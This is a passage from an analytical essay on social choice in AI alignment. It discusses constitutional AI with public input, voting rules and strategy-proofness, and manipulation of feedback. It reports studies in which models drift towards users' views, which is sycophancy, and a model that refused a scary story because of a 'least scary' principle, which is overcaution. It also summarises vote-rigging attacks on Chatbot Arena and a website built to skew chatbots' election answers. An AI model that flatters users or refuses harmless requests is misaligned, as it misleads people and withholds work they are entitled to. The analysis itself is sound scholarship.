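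An outcome that is divisible in one case can be shared in another. If users of a social network disagree about swearing, each can have a personal filter. A filter doesn't help if a post reveals somebody's home address, because the person named is harmed whatever readers have chosen to see. Steering works best when the people who choose a perspective also bear the consequences, but the primary stakeholder in a decision is often somebody else.

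### Can one system be fair to all its stakeholders?

In a 2026 manuscript, *Unified AI Alignment Is Impossible*, Henselmans, Libert and two co-authors argue that fairly aligning a single system with multiple stakeholders is, in Libert and colleagues' summary, "impossible as such". Libert and colleagues link the obstacle to paradoxes like Amartya Sen's, which they say cannot arise when every stakeholder prefers the same option and every relevant authority permits it.

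Sen's paradox is an obstacle to some kinds of fairness. In the example of the prude and the lewd neighbour, no rule can let each man decide about his own reading and also respect every preference they share. But the conflict depends on nosy preferences, the Stanford chapter's term for preferences about other people's business. If each man cared only about his own reading, the neighbour would read the book, the prude wouldn't, and nobody would object. Even with nosy preferences, a system could protect each man's choice and let the neighbour read the book. That result is inefficient, because both men would prefer the prude to read it, but it doesn't clearly treat either of them unfairly.

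*Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a related proof, with explicit assumptions, that no single policy can satisfy everyone. Each group classifies every action in a given situation as acceptable or unacceptable, and a policy is universally aligned if it takes only actions that all groups accept. The paper assumes that each group is consistent, that at least two groups disagree about some action, and that the system may not avoid the disagreement by doing something no group accepts, such as giving an empty reply.

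The conclusion doesn't follow from those assumptions. Suppose a model can argue for assisted dying, argue against it or summarize the debate. One group accepts the argument for it or the summary, and the other accepts the argument against it or the summary. All three assumptions hold, yet a model that always summarizes the debate satisfies both groups. The proof needs the stronger assumption that in some situation no action is acceptable to everyone, which parts of the paper's discussion suggest. With that assumption the result is true, but it nearly restates the assumption.

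A second, more informative result in the paper is that sharing decisions equally can leave every group dissatisfied once there are enough groups. Suppose each group gives its favourite action a value of 1 and every other action a low value, ε, and finds a policy acceptable if its average value is at least τ. If N groups get equal shares of the decisions, each group's average is 1/N + (1 − 1/N)ε. With ε = 0.2 and τ = 0.5, two groups get 0.6 each and are satisfied, but three groups get about 0.47 each and are not. Again, this assumes that there is no good compromise. If all three groups valued some action at 0.6, always choosing that action would satisfy them all.

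So I don't think the general claim holds. In some shared decisions, every available option is unacceptable to somebody, and no alignment method changes that. Two separate systems would do no better, because there would still be only one chemical plant or one patient to decide about. When outcomes can be divided, one steerable system can satisfy all its users by treating them differently. "Fair" may also refer to the procedure. People who lose a properly run vote don't usually think it was unfair to them, although they may if they lose every time.

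### Disagreement in conversation and unequal power

A model can represent a population's views accurately without exposing anyone to disagreement. If a chatbot agrees with whatever its users say about assisted dying, 60 per cent of them hear that the law should allow it for the terminally ill, 25 per cent hear that the law should ban it, and so on. Each user hears only their own opinion, yet the chatbot passes a test of distributional pluralism because its answers match the survey exactly.

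Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that the typical failure of models trained with RLHF is agreeing too readily. Annotators sometimes prefer well-written agreement to a correct objection, and reward models learn the same preference. The paper recommends that in conversation, a model should say when its view is one of several reasonable ones, point out conflicts between the user's view and others, and change its position only for good reasons. For example, a model has reason to reconsider if a user reports that safeguards against abuse have failed in a country that allows assisted dying, but not if the user just repeats the same claim more angrily.

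In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both models tended to move towards the user's view, and the reasons behind their changes of position scored poorly for quality. Both models are now old and the samples were small (198 and 100), so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

The criticism applies most strongly to tests that average over users. A model that explains the other views to someone who has just said they support a ban keeps disagreement visible in that conversation. Developers could check for this by including the user's opinion in the test prompt. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that methods for covering a range of views are still necessary, and that any scheme for scoring "principled" changes of mind builds in somebody's idea of a good reason. Users sometimes have good reason to want only one side. The chaplain asked for the Catholic case, so a sentence noting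 that others disagree is probably enough.

Another objection concerns power. LaCroix argues that even if people who disagree about values agreed on a fair procedure for setting a system's objectives, other sources of misalignment would remain, since AI systems also depend on networks of labour and data extraction. Steering has the same limitation, because the developer decides which perspectives are available and which one is the default, and can change both. In LaCroix's example of predictive policing, a choice of perspectives would help the police officers who use the software, but the residents of the neighbourhoods it sends them to are not users and would not get to choose.

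One reply is that publishing a list of perspectives, or of reward functions and their weights, gives outsiders something specific to challenge, which ordinary RLHF does not do. That is an improvement, but it helps the residents only if someone has to answer their challenge.

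## Public input on the written principles of an AI system

A developer can ask people what principles a model should follow, write the most widely supported ones into a document and train the model on it, instead of collecting judgements of single responses. This is close to the search for shared principles that Gabriel favours over adding up preferences, except that people usually still vote on the principles. A principle covers responses that no annotator has seen, and outsiders can read it and object to it. But people who agree on the wording of a principle may not agree on what it requires.

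### How a document enters training

Anthropic's constitutional AI trains a model in two stages, using a list of principles called a constitution. In the first stage, the model answers a set of provocative prompts, criticizes each answer against a principle and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes pairs of responses, and a language model picks the better one according to a principle drawn at random from the list. Developers train a reward model on these picks, as they do with annotators' picks in ordinary RLHF. They still use human comparisons to train the model to be helpful.

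Because training draws principles at random, an idea that appears in several principles has more influence than one that appears in only one. The Borda rule applies here too, with principles taking the place of voters.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI calls it a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. It ranks instructions by who gives them, so a user can change some defaults but not the limits that OpenAI sets.

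### Collective Constitutional AI

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write a constitution and trained a model on it. They believe theirs was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the United States population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which its tools did not track. The researchers invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot studies without this filter had attracted a lot of spam.

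Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements of their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant.

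The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275. Some of the statements they considered irrelevant were serious proposals. For example, the researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything.

To choose among the 275, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it, multiplied by the same share for the second. Suppose the groups contain 80 and 20 per cent of participants:

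| Statement | Agreement in the large group | Agreement in the small group | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 50% | 88% | 0.49 |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

More people agree with the first statement, but the second gets the higher score. Multiplying has the same effect here as in Nash welfare, and a group's size does not affect its weight. A small group can therefore block a statement it dislikes, but only if the software recognizes it as a group, so a minority scattered across both groups has no such protection.

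Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the existing constitution, which put the threshold at 0.723. They wanted a document of similar length so that the training method would work unchanged. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably close to the threshold. If votes were spread evenly, each statement had about 140, roughly 70 per group, and chance alone could move a score near the threshold by about 0.1 either way. A second sample of the same public might well have produced a noticeably different list.

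The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions ("AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful"), which left 75 principles. Anthropic's constitution had 58, and by their count about half the concepts overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to promote than behaviour to avoid.

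Participants mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public participation could cut across partisan divides. That reading is generous, since few people will vote against "most friendly" or "as truthful as possible". The method also left out statements on which the two groups conflicted. One put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

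The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seed. Paid raters compared the models' helpfulness and harmlessness. Their choices became Elo scores, the kind used to rank chess players, with an existing Anthropic model set at zero:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
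| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, and it barely meets the threshold. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. On a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, religion and disability.

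On a test built from opinion surveys, the public model's answers matched Americans' political views slightly less well than the other model's, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. Declining fits the principles on impartiality. People may want a chatbot to keep out of politics without wanting it to share their politics, so how closely a model's answers match people's views is a poor measure of whether it does what the public asked.

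Some principles had effects that their supporters may not have expected. One was "Choose the response that is least scary", and the public model refused a request for a very scary story about death. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote the story. Participants had voted on principles without seeing any model responses, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing examples in future. However, the public model explained why the moon landings were real, while the other model declined to take a view.

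The experiment shows that a public process can produce a usable model with little loss of ability. It is weaker evidence that the model follows the public's principles, because the researchers had no direct measure of this and relied on a few revealing examples. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

### OpenAI's collective alignment work

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), by contrast, participants judged responses, and researchers inferred principles from their judgements. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values matter. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking and rated criteria for a good answer.

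OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same responses. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it read the Spec. Its rankings might have matched people's nearly as often without the Spec. Ranking the responses again with no Spec, or with a deliberately bad one, would show how much of the agreement came from the Spec.

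OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into changes. In one, a reasoning model proposed edits and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed edits, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read comments from a million people.

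The participants' role was advisory, and OpenAI decided what to do with the proposals after an internal review. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. It says that changes to the highest-ranking rules were less likely to pass. Reviewers had some good reasons to hesitate, because a participant judging one political message has no reason to consider what happens if a system sends millions of them. But nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

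In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the roughly 15,000 criteria from this study, which cover 986 prompts. People had rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). The full dataset keeps conflicting criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another was to include the Islamic context. A condensed version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and for this question it dropped the criterion about Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues say the condensed version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

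Even the full version needs an aggregation rule to score a response. For each criterion it meets, a response earns the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average therefore adds 10 points, as does one that a single person wrote and rated 10. Participants never saw the criteria that others wrote, so one person's strong support could count as much as moderate support from 16 people. Hitzig and colleagues present the formula as one option among many and published the raw data so that others could try different ones.

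In a follow-up with 982 people and new responses to 140 of the prompts, a given person preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. The condensed criteria did as well as the full set on both measures, but criteria can predict the crowd's average without keeping the minority's reasons.

Neither company has handed the drafting of its main document to the public. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts for the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which is a different kind of consultation from a representative poll. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a guide for situations that instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's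 *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company says it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model. It is unclear whether survey results influenced the choice of the five values.

### AI-assisted deliberation

Participants in these exercises voted or ranked alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting people discuss the principles could produce a more considered result. Discussion is slow in large groups, so some researchers have used language models to help with it.

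The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, a reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select one. Members criticize the chosen statement in writing, and the system uses their criticisms to draft new statements.

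Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided after the process than before. The revised statements included minority objections while keeping to the majority's position. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine outperforms a skilled mediator. The machine is also designed to produce a single shared statement, which isn't possible for some groups.

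Generative social choice looks for several statements. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, describes it as a way to extend voting theory to open-ended outcomes, where nobody can list all the options in advance. Fish, Gölz and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, use a language model to draft a statement that a given set of people would support and to predict how strongly a given person would agree with a given statement.

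Suppose five statements are to represent 100 people, with each statement representing 20 of them. The method compares possible statements by the rating each gets from its twentieth-strongest supporter, and picks the one where that rating is highest. It assigns this statement to its 20 strongest supporters, sets those people aside and repeats the search for the rest. If the model's drafts and predictions are accurate, the method guarantees that no 20 people would all give a missing statement a certain rating, such as 8 out of 10, or higher while all rating their assigned statements below it. In a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the five statements.

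### Giving a minority its share of the principles

The same idea applies when people choose from a fixed list. Suppose 100 people must choose five principles. Sixty of them put individual liberty first and approve five liberty principles. The other 40 put the common good first and approve five common-good principles. Under plain approval voting, the five principles with the most approvals win, so the liberty principles, with 60 approvals each, take all five places over the common-good principles, with 40 each.

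Proportional approval voting gives diminishing credit for each further principle a person likes. The first one on the list that a person approves adds 1 point, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The rule picks the list with the most points:

| Liberty principles | Common-good principles | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 137 | 0 | 137 |
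| 4 | 1 | 125 | 40 | 165 |
| 3 | 2 | 110 | 60 | 170 |
| 2 | 3 | 90 | 73 | 163 |

The winning list has three liberty principles and two common-good ones, matching the 60 to 40 split. If the ballot also included five principles that all 100 people approved, both rules would choose those instead.

Group-aware consensus would score all ten principles zero, because each has no support in one of the groups. This prevents the majority from choosing every principle, but it does so by leaving the subject out, so the model or its developer has to settle the question without guidance. This is roughly what happened to the two conflicting statements in the experiment by Huang and colleagues.

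*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) criticizes that experiment because its process "provides no formal guarantees" and doesn't draw on established results from social choice. The paper proposes choosing a constitution by multi-winner voting, which social choice theorists study as a way to elect committees. The candidates would be principles, and designers could choose a voting rule for its proven properties. For example, proportional approval voting ensures that if 20 of the 100 people all approve the same principle, at least one of them approves something on the final list.

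The criticism is fair, although group-aware consensus does guarantee that a statement with no support in one of the groups cannot score above zero. The proposal also leaves a problem for the training stage. If each comparison uses one of the five principles, picked at random, the majority's three will decide 60 per cent of the comparisons on which the two sides conflict. The reward model will then score the majority's preferred response higher, and training that pushes hard towards high scores will produce that response nearly every time. A proportional constitution therefore also needs a proportional training method, or the minority could have two principles in the document and almost no effect on the model.

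Bachmann and colleagues also suggest testing finished systems, for example by comparing a system's output with what it would have produced without public input. If everyone prefers the version without public input, the process has gone wrong. Huang and colleagues already had the two models needed for a similar test, but paid raters compared them, judging helpfulness and harmlessness. Asking the 1,002 participants which model they preferred would have tested more directly whether the process had served them.

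### Who took part

A larger sample would make the result depend less on chance. Qiu proves that the number of judgements needed for a reliable result grows with the range of policies under consideration, and that halving the error takes roughly four times as many judgements. But the proof assumes a random sample of the population, and none of these exercises used one.

Huang and colleagues' filter excluded people with little knowledge of AI, at a time when about 42 per cent of Americans had not heard of ChatGPT. OpenAI required participants to read English, though they could write in their own language. Everyone needed an internet connection. Better recruitment, translation, more time for explanation and in-person sessions could fix much of this.

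Small children, unconscious patients, animals and people not yet born cannot take part. Participants can vote with others in mind, and the principle on access for people with disabilities probably drew support from many people without disabilities. But such concern for others is unreliable. The public's constitution had no close match for the principle in Anthropic's own constitution about whether a response would be suitable for children, and none of the public's 75 principles mentions animals or future generations.

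## Strategic feedback and manipulation

People who do take part may not report what they really think. Every rule described so far takes ballots at face value, but a participant who knows how a developer will combine the answers can sometimes get a better result by giving a false one. With the 23 voters from earlier sections, two false ballots are enough to change the winner under all three rules:

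| Rule | Honest winner | Voters who lie | Their false ballot | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | C | 2 of the 9 who rank B, C, A | B, A, C | B |
| Instant runoff | A | 2 of the 9 who rank B, C, A | C, B, A | C |
| Ranked pairs | B | The 2 who rank C, B, A | C, A, B | C |

In each case, the voters who lie prefer the new winner to the old one. Under the Borda rule, they move C to the bottom because it is their favourite's main rival. But if five or more of the nine do this, A, their true last choice, gets enough points to win.

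### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by submitting a false ballot, whatever the others submit. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a strategy-proof rule must be a dictatorship, meaning that it always picks the favourite of one particular voter, if it accepts any rankings the voters might hold, picks a single winner without using chance, and can elect at least three different options.

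The theorem shows only that somebody could gain by lying in some election. It doesn't show how often such chances arise or whether voters would notice them. Conitzer and colleagues point out that people have less incentive to lie if they don't know the rule or the other ballots, but that developers can't count on this ignorance. Publishing the rule, as Mishra recommends, also makes it easier to exploit.

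Training often uses a whole ranking instead of a single winner, which might seem to offer a way out. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that voters want the collective ranking to agree with their own on as many pairs as possible. With three options, the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that agrees best with all the ballots, is strategy-proof in this sense. With four or more, Lederer proved that no strategy-proof rule treats all voters equally and respects unanimous preferences. (The proof covers even numbers of voters, or multiples of four if there are exactly four options.)

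The result for three options also depends on what voters care about. The Kemeny rule ranks the honest ballots B, C, A. If the two voters who rank C, B, A submit C, A, B instead, the result becomes C, A, B. Each result differs from their true ranking on one pair, so by Lederer's measure they gain nothing. But if the developer then trains the policy hard towards the top-ranked response, only first place matters, and the two voters gain because their favourite, C, has replaced B at the top.

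Lederer also calculated how much a voter can gain by lying in the worst case. Under the Borda rule, the ratio between what a voter gets by lying and by being honest has no limit, because an honest voter may agree with the result on no pair of options. A rule that ranks options by the lowest position any voter gives them limits the ratio to the number of options minus two. But with hundreds of annotators, nearly every option would come last on somebody's ballot, so this rule would mostly produce ties.

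### Averages and medians

Numerical ratings also let people lie by exaggerating. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three annotators think that a response deserves 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, so the honest average is 5. If the first annotator reports 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 that this annotator considers right. The other two can retaliate by each reporting 9, which raises the average to the 6 they wanted, and the first annotator can't go any lower. The developer then has ratings of 0, 9 and 9, although none of the annotators holds such an extreme view.

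If the developer uses the median, the first annotator's 0 has no effect, because the median of 0, 6 and 6 is still 6. An annotator whose true rating is below the median can move it only by reporting a number above it, which would push the result further from their true rating. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategy-proof whenever each person wants the result to be as close as possible to their own number.

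In training, however, the score of one response matters only in comparison with the scores of others. Suppose three annotators honestly rate two responses:

| Response | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Y | 8 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The first annotator prefers Y, but X has the higher median. If this annotator rates X at 0, X's median falls to 5 and Y wins.

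### Strategy-proof learning from comparisons

Responses also differ in many ways at once, which gives annotators more ways to misrepresent their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and two features, which could be warmth and detail. Response a scores 0.5 on both. Response b scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on detail. One annotator cares only about warmth and the other only about detail, so the total utility of a is 1 and that of b is 0.75. A method that maximizes total welfare picks a. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike detail as much as they like warmth, the apparent total for a drops to 0.5, and the method picks b. The first annotator's real utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

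MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, is also vulnerable to similar lies. In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can destroy almost all of the achievable welfare by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of feature weights that best explains one annotator's comparisons. It has four steps:

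1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately.
2. Find the range of weights that are plausible for each annotator, given how few comparisons they made.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the policy whose worst score under any of these medians is highest.

The method assumes that a policy can combine the features in any way, for example by becoming more detailed without becoming less warm. Under that assumption, training pushes each feature up or down according to the sign of its median weight, much like a separate majority vote on each one. Someone who likes detail therefore cannot benefit from voting against it and may end up with less of it.

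This assumption fails if a and b are the only responses available, because choosing more warmth means giving up detail. Suppose three annotators have these weights:

| Annotator | Warmth | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With the median weights, a scores 0.5 and b scores 0.45, so a wins. The first annotator slightly prefers b (0.75 to 0.7) and can get it by claiming to dislike detail. That lowers the median weight on detail to 0, and b then wins 0.45 to 0.3. Real responses involve many such trade-offs. For example, more detail usually makes an answer longer.

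Even when the assumption holds, the method is only approximately strategy-proof, because errors in the estimates can change the sign of a median. The most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons each person makes, so quadrupling that number halves the possible gain. The comparisons must also cover the whole range of policies that false reports could produce.

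The protection reduces welfare in two ways. First, estimation errors matter more as the number of annotators grows. If that number doubles, each person must make about four times as many comparisons to keep this part of the loss steady. Second, the method replaces the average weight with the median. Kleine Buening and colleagues' bound on this loss shrinks as more annotators join, but only if the median and the average converge, which they need not do if opinion is lopsided. If 60 per cent of people give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40 per cent give it 1, the average is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many people take part. The method would then follow the majority even though its preference is weak. The median limits the effect of exaggeration because it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, so it also leaves out sincere strong feelings.

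Developers could instead reward honest feedback. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), a platform weights its workers' feedback so that honest workers gain more influence or payment in the long run. Any such scheme needs a way to recognise honest feedback, which is easier when answers are right or wrong than when people disagree about values.

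### Random dictatorship

Drawing one ballot at random and following it is strategy-proof. Your ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then you get whatever you put first, so you have no reason to put anything but your true favourite there. Gibbard later showed that, even when chance is allowed, a strategy-proof rule must be a random mixture of dictatorships and rules that only ever choose between two fixed options.

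Few people would want a random dictatorship, because it never picks a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Suppose 100 people each want a chatbot to use their own dialect, which no one else understands, and everyone would be almost as happy with the standard language. The rule picks one person's dialect, so total welfare is about a hundredth of what the standard language would give. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar case to prove that, with k annotators and no restrictions on preferences or policies, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare.

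When a system only chooses between two options at a time, a majority vote on each choice is a less drastic alternative to random dictatorship. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that majority voting is strategy-proof too in this setting, if utilities add up across choices.

### Duplicate identities

A strategy-proof rule stops people from gaining by casting false ballots, but it does not stop them from gaining by casting extra ones. In the rating example, the annotator who thinks the response deserves a 3 could open two more accounts and report 3 from each. The ratings would then be 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median would drop from 6 to 3 even though no rating is false. Under random dictatorship, the two extra accounts would raise this annotator's chance of deciding the outcome from one in three to three in five.

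Conitzer and colleagues call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can benefit from using several accounts. They note that this property matters for online votes but not for a show of hands at a meeting. A developer can also check identities or recruit a known panel, though checks may deter people with good reason to stay anonymous. Someone who legitimately casts a second ballot, such as a proxy voting for a patient, may still use it for their own ends.

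Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, has to guard against manipulation. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), its defences include a limit on votes from each internet address, a test to keep out bots, and software that looks for malicious users.

Researchers have simulated attacks on the site's ranking of models. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that a few hundred extra votes could raise a model's position. The most efficient attacks also used votes on pairs that did not include the favoured model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), which used more than 100,000 past votes, describes a simple version in which the attacker votes for the favoured model whenever it appears, and otherwise for the worse of the two models,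 to lower the favoured model's stronger rivals. The two voters who moved C to the bottom of their Borda ballots used the same tactic.

### Changing the voters instead of the votes

False ballots and extra accounts are only some of the ways to manipulate a collective decision. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, counts any action that alters a society's combined values in the actor's favour. Baum sorts these actions by what they change and by whether they happen when people design the system or when they use it:

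| What changes | Example in design | Example in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who has standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| How values are measured | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| How values are combined | Draw voting districts to favour one side | None (Baum treats every such change as design) |

The design column describes the more immediate concern. Several rules may be ethically defensible, so designers can work out which one gives the result they want and then defend it on principle. In the example with 23 voters, a designer who wants A to win can argue for instant runoff, and one who wants C to win can argue for the Borda rule.

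Developers can also manipulate results through their decisions about measurement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed annotators who gave highly inconsistent answers. This reversed the majority's judgement of what was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. There are good reasons to remove such answers, but a developer who tried several filters and kept the most convenient one would be manipulating the result.

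In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a very powerful AI system that follows the values of everyone alive. A second country then kills the first country's whole population, so the system follows the survivors' values. Past killing has a similar effect. Baum argues that humanity's combined values might look quite different today without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, who tend to give more moral weight to non-humans and future generations. If AI systems gained standing, someone could win a vote by copying the software.

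But changing people's values or standing isn't always wrong. Teachers and campaigners try to change what others value, and the women's suffrage movement changed who could vote. Baum suggests three ways to judge such influence: whether an existing collective process approves of it, whether it improves how a system counts, measures or combines values, and whether an independent ethical theory supports it. Killing rivals passes the second test if the system is supposed to count only living people, because the system still counts all the living correctly. It fails the first test only where a collective process has outlawed it. Under a dictatorship whose laws did not come from such a process, only the third test could rule it out.

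A vote can't supply this standard, because the manipulation has already changed its result. One could instead use the values people held before anyone interfered. That would deal with the attack on the first country, but somebody has to choose the date, and choosing one after the genocide of Indigenous peoples means accepting the genocide's effects.

### Observed and modelled manipulation

There is fairly strong evidence that people change their behaviour when they know they are training an AI system. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Participants who knew that their choices would train an AI proposer changed their behaviour to teach it to make fair offers, even when they would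 not benefit themselves. They kept up the new behaviour after the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train anything.

This doesn't show that annotators calculate how to exploit a voting rule. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) describes three further experiments in which participants could have earned more by accepting unfair offers and so training an AI to accept them too. They rejected the offers, which suggests they acted on intuition. Treiman also warned, in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, that other people "might have different agendas".

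Kleine Buening and colleagues construct their attacks on reward learning mathematically, and the attacks on Chatbot Arena are simulations on past votes. Baum gives real historical examples but only hypothetical attacks on AI systems. None of this work documents annotators who lied to steer a deployed model.

People have also influenced chatbots through websites that the chatbots cite. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses a Washington Post investigation of the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the United States elections. In the newspaper's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22 per cent of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 per cent. The site's creator did not need to become an annotator or cast a vote, so a strategy-proof rule for combining feedback would not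 have stopped him.

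## Who counts, and what a vote does without the party most affected

Even if every participant gives honest feedback and the developer combines it using a carefully chosen rule, the result depends on who participated. This matters most when the primary stakeholder, the party with the most at stake, cannot give feedback.

### Decisions that come before the vote

Baum argues that designers cannot leave the decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation to the AI system itself. Two proposals seem to offer a way to do this. In coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, a superintelligent system would work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is, and act on that. In "bottom-up" ethics, a system learns moral behaviour from the people it deals with, roughly as a child does.

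Proposals to combine people's values appeal to those who think it unfair for a few programmers to impose their ethics on everyone, and to programmers who would rather not make ethical decisions. Baum replies that programmers have to make some anyway. A group can vote on who should have a vote, but that vote also needs a list of voters. Women in the United States first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. A system that works out "what people want" likewise has to start with a decision about which people count.

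Another defence of voting is that crowds make better decisions than individuals. Baum points out that "better" needs a standard that doesn't come from the crowd, or the argument is circular. A designer who has such a standard has already chosen an ethical view.

The way researchers measure people's values can also reverse a result. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copies her driving will go fast, while one that follows her views on how people ought to drive will save energy. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6 per cent, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. Much of that spread seems to come from differences in research methods.

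Baum then considers who might have standing. Excluding murderers and others with dangerous values requires defining who they are, and ideas about madness and deviance have changed greatly over time. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, but Baum thinks their exclusion may not matter hugely as long as their parents count. Exclusion puts future generations at greater risk, since people tend to care less about the distant future than about the present. The oddest case is posthumans, people profoundly changed by technology. If only present-day humans count and most of them oppose such changes, a powerful system might prevent posthumans from ever existing.

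Livestock are a more immediate case, because robots already manage animals on some farms. Baum expects robots that learn only from humans to treat farm animals as they are treated now, or worse if the robots replace farmhands who felt some sympathy for them. Robots that also learned from the animals might find improvements that cost the farmer nothing, but they might also conclude that they should set the animals free.

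### AI systems that could outvote everyone

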